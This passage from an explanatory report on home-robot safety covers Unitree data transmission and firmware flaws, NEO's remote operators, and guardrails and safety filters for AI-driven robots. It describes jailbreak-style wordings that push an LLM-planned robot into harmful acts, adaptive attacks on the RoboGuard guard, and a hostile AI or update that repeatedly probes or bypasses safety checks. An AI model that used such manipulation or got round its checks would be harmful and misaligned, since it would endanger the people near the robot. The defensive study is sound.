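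### Data sent to outside servers

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre also examined what data the G1 sends out of the home. They recorded the data inside the robot, just before encryption, so they could read it. In a ten-minute session on 9 September 2025, the robot sent a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes to servers that the researchers say are in China.

The reports covered:

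- the battery's voltage, current and temperature
- the robot's orientation
- the torque and temperature of every joint
- which motion, voice, camera and update services were switched on
- processor and memory use

A maker could use this information to spot a worn joint or a failing battery. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the robot sent it without notifying the user or getting explicit consent. In its statement on the Go1, Unitree had promised not to obtain user data without permission.

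The evidence that the G1 sends out sound and video is weaker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the robot a "covert surveillance node" because its microphones, cameras and laser scanner feed data into its internal message system, and it has software that could send some of that data out. They acknowledge that their limited inspection did not confirm that the robot does so.

Their figures also leave much of the traffic unexplained. One 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits a second, yet they give a rate of about 1.03 million bits a second for the same connection. The higher figure may describe a short burst, or the robot may have been sending other data they did not identify. A recording over several days would help show which.

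A G1 owner cannot easily block the robot's status reports, because the same pair of servers also coordinates updates, and blocking them could cut off security fixes. By contrast, Harishankar, the owner of the disabled iLife vacuum, could block its data servers and leave its update servers open.

In their audit, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also consider the G1's security design the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. They credit it with encrypted settings files, changing credentials, software tied to the individual machine and several layers of defence. They also say the firmware has no secrets built in, which contradicts their finding that all the robots share one key for wireless setup and another for the settings files. They do not explain how they arrived at the "industry average" in their comparison. If they are right about the rest of the industry, a household would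 not avoid these problems by buying another brand.

### Checking the software on a Go2

A version number is useful to an owner only if it is accurate. The robot's own software reports the number, so an intruder who controls that software could make it display the number of a safe version.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, studied the Go2's wireless setup, phone app, cloud accounts and hardware ports, and found ten weaknesses. Mistakes in the account system could let a stranger hijack the account linked to a robot or cancel the real owner's claim to the robot. The AI model applied its safety rules inconsistently across languages. Most importantly for verification, unprotected development ports let someone copy the entire firmware and alter it.

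If altered firmware runs normally, the owner has no obvious way to tell it from Unitree's. Someone who buys a used Go2, or gets one back from a repair shop, has to trust everyone who has handled it. Huang and colleagues recommend a protected root of trust, the fixed starting point for secure boot. To show the owner which software is running, the robot would also need something like remote attestation, in which protected hardware signs evidence about the software.

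Unitree's update files have a related weakness. Outsiders can alter the files and the robots will still accept them, according to a February 2026 catalogue entry reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2026-1442*. Unitree encrypts the files, but an attacker can obtain what is needed to decrypt them. A digital signature would prevent this tampering if the robot checked it properly.

The entry covers every product Unitree offered on 26 February 2026. According to the entry, nobody had publicly described a way to install an altered file without the owner's knowledge. The more immediate danger is therefore that an owner installs a file from an untrustworthy source. SecurityLab's *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности* (2026) reports that the American government's July 2026 ban was also based partly on concerns about tampering with updates.

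Stricter checks could also hinder security research. Laflamme and his colleague used software from a hobbyist community to get into their Go2 and study it. If Unitree locked its robots completely, fewer outsiders could find flaws like the ones it has since repaired.

### Relying on updates alone

Unitree's record in 2026 is a fair test of what updates can do, because the company cooperated. It answered Laflamme, paid him and corrected its server before he published. Even so, it didn't release new firmware until September, more than three months after he discovered the server weakness in May. For the last five days before that release, his description of the flaws was public, and G1 EDU owners had no confirmed way to remove them.

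Fixing one flaw also did not make the surrounding software safe. The September 2025 flaw and the G1 EDU's Bluetooth flaw were both in the part of the firmware that sets up Wi-Fi. Unitree had improved security by then by abandoning the single shared key, but Laflamme found other mistakes in the same part. More will probably turn up, and attackers may find some of them before researchers do.

Owners should still install the updates, but an update can restore a software limit only after someone has found the flaw, the maker has repaired it and the robot has received the new version. Until then, an intruder who controls the motion computer can remove the limit. A 41-kilogram robot that shares a room with a child needs a separate part, which the motion computer cannot override, to enforce any limit on speed or force.

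## Rules for robots driven by a third party's AI model or a remote operator

A safety limit can weaken even when nobody breaks into the robot or updates it. Some robots send the owner's requests to an AI model on another company's servers. When that company replaces the model, the robot's next decision comes from the new one. Secure boot and signed updates do not detect the change, because the files on the robot stay the same.

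eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes the AI in NEO, 1X's home humanoid, as a mix of OpenAI models and 1X's own. With such a robot, the owner has a contract with the maker, and the maker has one with the model's supplier. The owner normally has no agreement with the supplier and so no right to hear about a change. Parents who run OpenMoxie are an exception, because they hold their own OpenAI accounts, but an account alone does not let them keep a model that OpenAI withdraws.

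### Silent model replacement

A supplier can change the model's parameters, the filters around it or its default settings without changing the product name. Most of these changes are probably improvements. A newer model may recognise more hazards, and a supplier that finds a dangerous flaw can correct it for every robot at once. But the maker tested its robot with the old model. The new model might interpret "clear the table" to include the lit candles, or phrase its plans in a way that the maker's software misreads. If the supplier gives no notice, the maker may not learn of the change until a customer complains.

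Makers have some protection against changes to a supplier's model. They can pay for a fixed version, though they have to switch when the supplier retires it, and their contracts can require notice and time for testing. A maker can also run the model on the robot, so that a new version arrives only as a signed update. This requires a powerful onboard computer. NEO has one, and according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), that computer handles perception, decisions and safety-critical functions without heavy cloud computing. Running the model on the robot shifts control from the supplier to the maker but gives the owner none.

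If the model stays on the supplier's servers, the maker needs remote attestation to identify the version in use. Without it, the maker can only repeat the same tests regularly and compare the answers.

### How RoboGuard turns a rule into a limit

A maker can also check the model's plans before the robot carries them out. RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to turn general rules into precise limits for the robot's surroundings. Ordinary software then compares the plan with those limits.

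Before the robot starts work, its designer writes the rules in plain language and lists the actions the robot can perform, such as "goto" for driving to a place and "inspect" for examining an object. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.

As the robot works, it builds a map of objects, places and the connections between places. RoboGuard gives the map, the rules and the list of actions to its own language model. This model does not receive the user's request, so a cleverly worded request cannot influence it directly. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model, but it is unrelated to the protected key that secure boot relies on.

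The model works through each rule and writes the limits in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Suppose the map of a home includes a staircase. The rule about hazardous areas might then produce this limit:

G(¬goto(staircase))

G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never drive to the staircase. The notation can also express order. With F for "at some later point", the formula G(goto(exit) → F(¬goto(exit))) lets the robot drive to an exit but not stay there and block it. RoboGuard joins the limits from all *n* rules into one condition, in which ∧ means "and":

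φ<sub>safe</sub> = φ<sub>1</sub> ∧ φ<sub>2</sub> ∧ … ∧ φ<sub>n</sub>

The checking stage uses no AI. It writes the plan as a sequence of actions, such as goto(kitchen), goto(staircase), inspect(vase), and converts the condition into a finite state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each action moves the machine to its next state, and the plan passes if the machine ends in an accepting state. Here, goto(staircase) leads to a state from which no later action can reach an accepting state, so RoboGuard rejects the plan.

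Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as a safe plan that follows the user's wishes as closely as possible, but their published algorithm returns either the whole original plan or the safety condition alone. It has no step for keeping the harmless part of the original plan, such as the trip to the kitchen.

The RoboGuard paper also proves that the output always satisfies the safety condition, whatever the original plan, but the proof covers only the checking stage. If the language model overlooks a hazard, the software enforces an incomplete list of limits. RoboGuard adds a limit to protect a person only once that person appears on the robot's map, so it does not protect anyone the robot's sensors miss.

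### RoboGuard's test results

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit or secretly watching someone, in ten wordings each. They ran all 70 requests on simulated maps of a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor area, for 210 trials per method. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, generated both the robot's plans and RoboGuard's limits. The researchers tried both plain wordings and wordings meant to make a language model ignore its safety training.

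| Request | Carried out without RoboGuard | Carried out with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless task | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, plain wording | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, most effective manipulated wording | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Harmful, wording adapted with full knowledge of the guard's limits and map | Not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard made a large difference, but the paper's conclusion slightly overstates it by giving a rate under 3% "even in adversarial settings", when the rate in the last row is higher. In a smaller experiment on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests. With so few requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, at the 95% confidence level.

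The harmless tasks the researchers gave the robot, such as finding a place to sit or checking whether a door was closed, were easy because none came close to breaking a rule. But a household would also ask its robot for a bread knife. Some of RoboGuard's failures involved objects that could also serve as weapons, such as a hammer, and a guard strict enough to prevent all of those failures might also stop the robot from fetching the knife.

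RoboGuard also needs a plan made of named actions, so it could not check the numerical goals in Figure's Helix 02. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may not suit cases where safety depends on the robot's dynamics, such as how fast an arm moves.

Whoever configures the robot can switch off RoboGuard's rules. In a simulated disaster, the researchers dropped the privacy rule because the robot had to find victims, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. With these changes, RoboGuard let through 2.5% of the manipulated requests, while 97.5% got through without it. This flexibility is useful, but the maker of a home robot would normally choose its rules.

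### When the guard's own model changes

A maker that uses RoboGuard still depends on its AI supplier, because a language model generates the limits. In one experiment in the simulated office building, the guard failed in 4.3% of trials. When the researchers stopped its model from reasoning step by step before answering, the failure rate rose to 12.8%. When they also raised the temperature, a setting that adds randomness to the output, from 0 to 0.5, the rate reached 25.7%. A supplier that cut back the model's reasoning to save money could therefore triple the failure rate without any change to the robot.

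Smaller changes are hard to detect. A failure rate of 2.3% means about 5 failures in 210 trials. A new model that doubled the rate would produce about 10, but a difference of five could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level, the maker would need roughly 1,000 trials with each version. A company could afford this. Each of RoboGuard's checks used about 4,300 tokens (the pieces of text that suppliers charge for), so 1,000 checks would use about 4.3 million. An owner at home has no practical way to run such a test.

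The maker also has to decide what the robot does when the guard's server doesn't respond. If the robot keeps operating without the check, a lost connection disables the rules.

### Gemini Robotics and the ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind relies more on the judgement of the model that controls the robot. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the model follows Google's content rules when it talks to people, considers safety before it acts, and triggers lower-level systems such as collision avoidance "when needed". Ideally, collision avoidance would also run when the model does not trigger it, because otherwise a single misjudgement could lead the model to choose an unsafe action and leave collision avoidance off.

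DeepMind uses the term "semantic safety" for the common-sense limits that apply around people, such as not storing bleach next to the juice. Nobody can list them all, so its researchers have tried to give models general written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank avoiding harm to humans above obeying them, and obedience above the robot's own survival. The researchers compared many sets of rules, which they call constitutions, and had software amend them. For one generated constitution, the amendments raised the alignment score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

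The score comes from ASIMOV, a set of test questions. Some show a picture, while others describe scenes based on real injury reports. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines alignment as the share of yes-or-no questions on which the model's answer matches human judgement, so the answers of a model using the amended constitution still differed from human judgement on about one question in five. ASIMOV-2.0, released with Gemini Robotics 1.5, covers rare injuries better and adds computer-generated video and tasks about physical constraints. It tests, for example, whether a model can assess how severe an injury could be and predict what an action would lead to.

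These tests measure judgement rather than behaviour. A model can correctly answer that a pan is too hot to hand to a child and still misjudge how far away the child is standing. The percentage also gives a needless refusal the same weight as a missed danger, although only the missed danger is likely to injure someone. It cannot be converted into an accident rate, because the questions are not a random sample of what happens in a home.

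DeepMind also trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models, which specialise in reasoning about physical scenes, on questions like these. This training may raise a model's score more than its safety. In the first tests, the Robotics-ER models performed about as well as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers claim only "some initial assurances".

Each score applies to the version that DeepMind tested. DeepMind can change the trained behaviour with each release, so a new model needs a new test. It is developing software that continually searches its models for weaknesses, which would suit models that change often. The company that assembles the request, usually the robot's maker, can also shorten or drop the written rules if they reach the model as text alongside the request.

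### NEO's human operators

A person often controls NEO in place of its AI model. Owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through chores it has not learned, according to the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). A 1X employee steers the robot from the company's headquarters in California and can see and hear through it, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, admitted that operators would do most of the work at first, The Jerusalem Post reports. Even in a July 2026 video of NEO's new hands, engineers pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements, according to *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), which cites Wired.

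Few paying customers, if any, have lived with this arrangement. 1X took orders for 10,000 robots within five days of the launch in October 2025 and announced full-scale production in April 2026, but it gave its own staff priority for the first robots. Its target for the first customer deliveries was still the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. An October headline in Компьютерра that humanoids had finally reached apartments is weak evidence that 1X has begun delivering to customers.

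1X has described several limits in interviews and at the launch. Owners set most of them in an app.

| Limit | Who sets it | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Times when an operator may take control | Owner | Does the robot enforce this, or 1X's server? |
| Tasks an operator may perform | Owner | What stops an operator from doing something else? |
| No-go zones | Owner | Do they also apply when the robot acts on its own? |
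| Blurring of people in the video | Owner | Does the robot blur the video before sending it? |
| No hot, sharp or very heavy objects | 1X | Does software enforce this, or only the operators' instructions? |

The Robot Report describes the no-go zones as places the robot will never enter, while Ynetnews' *NEO* mentions only a ban on entering them under remote control. If the ban is that narrow, NEO could still enter a bedroom marked as a no-go zone when operating autonomously.

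The ban on hot, sharp and very heavy objects comes from Børnich, as reported in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. NEO's hardware does not fully explain the ban. The robot can lift more than 150 pounds (68 kilograms), and a hand that can screw in a light bulb can presumably hold a knife, so 1X could probably relax the ban with an update. Jang and colleagues promise new abilities with every update, and after pre-orders opened, 1X announced a new AI model that lets NEO generate its own actions in many situations. Early buyers will receive a robot whose AI has changed since they ordered it.

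1X says that nobody can take control of NEO without the owner's approval, but owners who refuse operator sessions give up most of the chores for now. Owners can also opt out of helping to improve NEO, according to a company statement in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. But Jungco (2025) reports in *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Promises Help With Household Chores* that Børnich describes sharing data as a "social contract" that buyers accept. Neither the launch announcement nor the pre-order terms mention a right to decline updates. Blocking NEO on the home router may not keep an operator out, because the robot has its own 5G connection.

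1X has given buyers few written commitments so far. Its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) do not mention operators, no-go zones or updates. They describe the published specifications as a "general illustration" rather than a warranty. They also cap 1X's liability under those terms at the deposit, which Mielnik gives as $200. Firmer promises could appear in the Terms of Sale, which 1X presents at the time of purchase. A buyer can still cancel for a full refund within 14 days of the invitation to order. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) deals mainly with data from the company's website, such as payment details and browsing records. It does not mention the robot's cameras, and 1X can change it at any time.

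1X can switch off any of these limits, since it writes the app, employs the operators and controls the updates. The owner's settings also give little protection if 1X's service checks permissions as poorly as the services for the DJI, Shark and Unitree robots did. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who fears that police with a warrant could order an operator to search a home while the owner is out. This is speculation, but 1X could respond by stating who besides the owner may authorise a session.

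Rules for the AI model do not restrain a remote operator. RoboGuard checks plans from a language model, but an operator in a headset steers the robot without such a plan. NEO's soft body and slow movements, which Merritt (2026) describes in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, make an operator's mistake less dangerous. To apply a limit to both the operator and the AI, the robot has to enforce it after receiving a command from either one and before the motors move.

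## Speed, force and stopping limits beneath the AI

Control engineers have had a design for such a check since 1998, when the Simplex architecture appeared as a way to upgrade the software of a running machine. A capable but unproven controller runs the machine, and a small, thoroughly tested one takes over if the machine gets too close to danger. On a home robot, the check works the same way whether the capable controller is a neural network or a person in a headset.

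### A small controller that can overrule the AI

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system built for a wheeled rover. A neural network steers, a safe controller can only slow or stop the rover, and a safety monitor selects whether the network's or the controller's command reaches the motors.

All three run on one chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, divides the chip's cores, memory and ports between two virtual machines. Only the first, which runs the neural network, has internet access. The second reads the lidar (a laser distance sensor) and has the only connection to the motors, so the neural network can only propose a speed.

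The monitor receives new distance readings every 100 milliseconds. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor first caps the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a person confirms it may continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the neural network's top speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover weaved more, but the safe controller slowed it near the walls, and it reached the end of the course without an emergency stop. Nesti and colleagues concede that this was not a proper cyberattack. It changed a single number and did not test whether an intruder could break out of the AI's virtual machine.

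The design saves the cost of a second computer, but the safe side needed two of the chip's four cores, and the researchers had to divide the ports between the two sides. They also kept the safety distances at the robot's sides small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide, and many hallways in homes are narrower than that.

### Changing the AI without changing the limit

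A maker may replace a home robot's AI many times. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that a limit can hold through any replacement, even by a hostile AI, on three conditions:

- The AI has no way to reach the motors except through the check.
- The replacement leaves the check untouched, along with the method that estimates the robot's position and surroundings.
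- A tested fallback, such as a controlled stop, remains available and unchanged.

The probability that the robot ever breaks the limit is then at most

Γ + Σε<sub>t</sub> + η

Here Γ is the chance that the true situation ever falls outside the range the robot has estimated from its sensors. Each ε<sub>t</sub> is the chance that the check miscalculates at step t, which is zero if the check uses a fixed calculation with no random element. The last term, η, is the risk remaining in the fallback's design. The formula does not include the quality of the AI. A worse AI does not make the robot less safe, but it does make it less useful, because the robot refuses or stops more often.

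Ordinary home robots can easily fail to meet these conditions. An intruder who sends speed commands straight to the motors, as Feng and colleagues describe, bypasses the check. An update that replaces all the robot's software at once also replaces the check.

A check can also fail because the AI keeps trying. Suppose the check tests each proposed movement separately and wrongly accepts 5% of the dangerous ones. If the AI proposes ten dangerous movements and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. With fifty proposals, it is about 92%. Wan and colleagues propose calculating the whole set of permitted movements from the sensor data, without relying on anything the AI reports. A speed cap works this way, because it stays the same however many times the AI requests 2 m/s. But a rule that skips the check whenever the AI reports high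 confidence would give a hostile AI an easy way around it.

### The mathematics of a safety filter

A Simplex monitor switches from one controller to another. A safety filter leaves the AI in charge and corrects its commands, as Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, explain. The designer first chooses a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

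dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer sets. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one. A function that makes this possible is called a control barrier function.

Many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter searches for the one closest to the AI's command u<sub>AI</sub>:

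minimise ‖u − u<sub>AI</sub>‖² over all commands u that the motors can carry out and that satisfy dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

If the AI's command is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Take a robot moving straight towards a person who is standing still. Its state consists of the distance d and the speed v. If it brakes at a, it needs v²/(2a) to stop, so a suitable function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

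h = d − v²/(2a)

For a robot 0.5 m away that brakes at 2 m/s², h is zero or positive only if

v² ≤ 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, so v ≤ √2 ≈ 1.41 m/s

α determines how early the filter intervenes. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s, so h = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 m, and the AI commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². For an acceleration u, h changes at a rate of −v − vu/a, which here is −1 − u/2. The condition becomes −1 − u/2 + 0.25α ≥ 0, or u ≤ 0.5α − 2. With α = 1 per second, the filter makes the robot brake at 1.5 m/s². With α = 5, it lets the robot accelerate, but only at 0.5 m/s². Both settings are safe if the robot brakes without delay and measures perfectly, but the higher one leaves less margin for braking delays and measurement errors.

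Real robots react late. In 0.1 seconds, the time between two lidar readings on the rover, the robot travels another 0.1v before it starts to brake. The limit then follows from

0.1v + v²/4 ≤ 0.5
v² + 0.4v − 2 ≤ 0
v ≤ (−0.4 + √8.16)/2 ≈ 1.23 m/s

A tenth of a second therefore costs the robot about 13% of its speed.

### Errors in what the robot measures

A wrong distance reading is more dangerous. If the sensor reports 0.7 m when the person is 0.5 m away, the same calculation permits 1.49 m/s, a speed from which the robot needs the full 0.7 m to stop. It hits the person 0.2 m before it would have stopped, at √(2 × 2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.89 m/s. The impact speed grows with the square root of the error, so an error of only 5 centimetres still causes an impact at 0.45 m/s. A careful designer subtracts the largest likely error from every reading. If that error is 0.1 m, the robot treats 0.5 m as 0.4 m and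 may move at no more than 1.08 m/s.

The person may also be moving. The robot takes about 0.7 seconds to stop from 1.23 m/s. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed that factory safety calculations assume, covers 1.1 m in that time. The robot therefore has to move much more slowly near people who might step forward, or keep further away from them.

Better software cannot fully make up for poor sensors. Wan and colleagues consider two situations that look similar to the robot, where a movement is safe in one and dangerous in the other. Let A be the chance of wrongly permitting the movement in the dangerous situation and B the chance of wrongly refusing it in the safe one. Let δ measure how well the sensors distinguish the two, from 0 (identical readings) to 1 (always different). They prove that

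A + B + δ ≥ 1

For example, a robot may be asked to put a heavy box on a blanket that could be covering a sleeping cat. If δ is 0.3 and the robot is allowed to make the dangerous mistake at most 1% of the time, it must refuse at least 69% of the harmless requests. It can avoid this tradeoff by doing something that is safe in both situations, such as putting the box on the floor.

A filter on a humanoid may have to satisfy dozens of conditions at once, one for each pair of body part and obstacle, and sometimes no command satisfies them all. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that filters also have to solve an optimisation problem while the robot moves and can cause chattering, a rapid switching back and forth. Simplex avoids both problems, but it has to take over while the safe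 controller can still recover, and a cautious estimate of when recovery is possible makes the robot stop more often than it needs to. Neither method accounts for what the robot is carrying, so a check on the plan still has to enforce rules such as "do not hand a knife to a child".

### Safety filters on real humanoids

Researchers have tested filters on several humanoids since 2025, mostly on Unitree's G1. In *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025), a person steered a G1 among stationary obstacles for 100 seconds without trying to avoid them. The filter planned a short distance ahead and kept the robot's outline within the safe area. It also turned the robot to fit through a gap that was too narrow for it when facing forwards.

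*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) covers the whole body of another humanoid, the 33-joint TOCABI. The filter's tasks included keeping both hands inside a permitted space during tai chi movements and avoiding obstacles while a person operated the robot remotely. The control program and motor commands ran 2,000 times a second, so a filter can run fast enough for balancing, at least on a research robot.

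Some of these tests gave the filter better information than a home robot would have. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes two other filters tested on a G1. One received obstacle positions from an Apple Vision Pro headset, and the other assumed that the shape of the surroundings was already known. The switching study itself used a depth camera on the robot, which is closer to what a household robot could do.

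The clearest evidence of how much sensors matter comes from Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. Instead of designing a barrier function by hand, Li trained neural networks to estimate a safety value V for each state s:

V(s) = min{h(s), max<sub>a</sub> V(f(s, a))}

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows if the robot takes action a in state s. V is therefore the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it always chooses the safest action. When V for the AI's next command falls below a threshold, the filter substitutes a safer walking speed or direction.

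Li placed a bin near the G1's path in ten layouts and first tried filters trained only in simulation. Without a filter, the robot hit the bin every time.

| Sensors used by the filter | Runs with a collision, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 10 |
| Camera | 8 |
| Lidar | 3 |
| Lidar and camera | 2 |

With only ten runs, the true collision rate for the best filter could be from about 3% to 56%. The robot averaged 0.24 m/s with that filter, so slow walking alone did not prevent collisions. In simulation, the robot had hit something in only 30% of runs with the camera filter. Li then retrained the filters on 157 recordings from the real robot, but a maker cannot record in every customer's home. The neural networks also ran on an external computer with a desktop graphics card, which a $4,900 humanoid does not include.

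Bao and colleagues have also shown that attackers can exploit safety filters on humanoids, including on a real G1.

### Stopping a robot that balances

If a filter fails, someone may press the emergency stop. On most factory machines, this cuts the power and brings the machine to rest, but it makes a robot that balances on two legs fall. MIT Technology Review reports that a study group at IEEE, the engineers' association, considers falling the main safety problem of humanoids.

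The energy of a fall depends on the robot's mass m and on how far its centre of mass drops. Li gives the G1's mass as 35 kg. If its centre of mass drops 0.6 m, the fall releases

E = m × g × drop = 35 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 206 joules

At the 41 kg that Laflamme gives for the G1, a fall would release about 241 joules. The 35 kg robot walking at 1.41 m/s has ½ × 35 × 2 = 35 joules of kinetic energy. Cutting this robot's power to prevent a collision could therefore release about six times the energy of the collision. Only part of that energy would reach a person, but a toddler beside the robot might not be able to get out of the way.

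Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this problem the "fail-passive gap". A conventional machine can stay safely stopped without power or software, but a standing humanoid needs both. The conventional emergency stop they use for comparison cuts the power with two electrical switches and has a calculated dangerous failure rate of 1.45 per billion hours. A humanoid relies on balance software to stop safely, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software.

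Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a 3 by 1.5 metre factory cell around a G1 EDU. When someone breaks a light beam at the entrance or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller outside the cell sends a wireless command, and the robot stops and stands still. The electronics take a fraction of a second, and the robot takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, partly because it has to finish its step if one foot is in the air. Braking too hard can also make it fall.

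In the worst case the whole response takes about 1.1 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time. A factory can place the light beam far enough away, but in a home someone may come around a door much closer to the robot than that.

The researchers also cut communication in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22% at the 95% confidence level. More importantly, the stop command relies on the robot's balance software, which was working normally in every trial. A hostile update could replace that software and make the stop command unreliable.

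### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A humanoid can also get into positions from which it cannot stop safely, for example while leaning over a table. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise these positions in advance. They recorded a G1 picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. They loaded moments from these recordings into a simulator, triggered the emergency stop and noted whether the robot reached a stable standing position without falling or hitting anything. Most of the danger came while the robot was picking up or placing the object, when its upper body could hit something during the stop.

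On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments but raised false alarms in 30.0% of the safe ones. A robot that stopped at every alarm would probably finish few chores. In simulation, extra floor friction reduced the share of unsafe moments the monitor recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%. The feet could no longer slide slightly during an abrupt stop, so the robot's momentum tipped it over their edges. A monitor trained on a smooth floor might make similar mistakes on a thick carpet.

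Sun and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that their method can meet safety integrity level 2 because, with a stricter setting, it recognised more than 99% of unsafe moments. That figure comes from simulation, and the same setting misjudged 38% of safe moments. Accuracy on one task also does not give a failure rate for the whole safety function. Caiwu Ding, who worked on both studies, later wrote with his colleagues at Siemens that a monitor of this kind cannot by itself support certification.

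### Agility's Digit

The American company Agility Robotics has had to solve this problem for customers of Digit, its humanoid robot that moves goods in warehouses and factories. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new danger because Digit fell when it lost contact with the controller.

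Agility therefore put a safety computer inside the robot, which can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added what machine standards call a Category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that the motors keep their power while the robot slows down, then lose it. Digit also makes a controlled stop if communication fails.

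Digit crouches when it detects a possible hazard and lies down in a fetal position before it loses power, according to FutureParty, which quotes The Information. Crouching releases the energy of a fall gradually. If a 35 kg robot lowers its centre of mass enough to reduce the remaining drop from 0.6 m to 0.3 m, a fall releases 103 joules instead of 206. Once the robot is lying down, it can barely fall any further. But it needs a working balance controller, a moment of warning and free floor space to do this. A kitchen may not have the space, and in its account, Agility does not explain what keeps Digit balanced if the main control system has failed.

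Even with these measures, Agility's deployed Digits work behind barriers that separate them from employees. The company intends its next model to work near people, at a safe distance, without barriers. It says that work in homes will come later and will need far more advanced technology and more evidence of safety. At a 2025 trade show, Agility's Melonee Wise criticised the humanoid industry as "silent with regards to safety", Tech Briefs reports. Agility benefits commercially from strict expectations because it has already invested in meeting them, but its caution is consistent with the Siemens results.

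### Four places for a limit

A maker can put a speed or force limit in the AI computer, a separate safety processor, the motor controllers or the mechanics. In the table, the threat is a hostile update that carries a valid signature and replaces everything on the main computer.

| Place | Does the limit survive? | Cost in a cheap robot |
|---|---|---|
| AI computer | No | Almost nothing in parts |
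| Separate safety processor | Yes, if the main computer can neither rewrite nor bypass it | Extra processor, sensors, wiring and testing |
| Motor controllers | Yes, if the main computer cannot change their firmware or settings | Few extra parts, but less strength and speed |
| Mechanics | Yes | Smaller loads, bulkier covers, parts that wear |

A limit on the *AI computer* can use all the information the robot has, such as who is in the room, and is worth including to guard against ordinary mistakes. But Ding and colleagues point out that the G1's onboard computer is standard hardware without a safety rating, so a maker could not show how often such a limit would fail, even without an attack. The rover's hypervisor offers more protection at little extra cost in parts, as long as the update cannot replace it.

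A *separate safety processor* protects a limit better if its commands take priority at the motors. The maker can restrict changes to its program to a cable connection, but then every correction requires a service visit. The processor also needs its own sensors, because a hijacked main computer could send it false distances. Nesti and colleagues used lidar for the safety processor and left the camera to the AI side, since distances from camera images are less accurate. But lidar does not easily distinguish a child from a chair. Agility is using safety hardware and software from NVIDIA to build a system that detects people for its next Digit robot. That approach may suit an industrial robot better than one that costs less than $5,000.

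On a robot with legs, the safety processor also has to keep the machine upright. If a hostile update has replaced the balance software and the processor has no balance controller of its own, it can only let the robot keep running or make it fall. If the robot is low and on wheels, the processor can cut the power and the robot stays where it is. Such a robot may therefore be safer in a home than a humanoid with a sophisticated safety filter.

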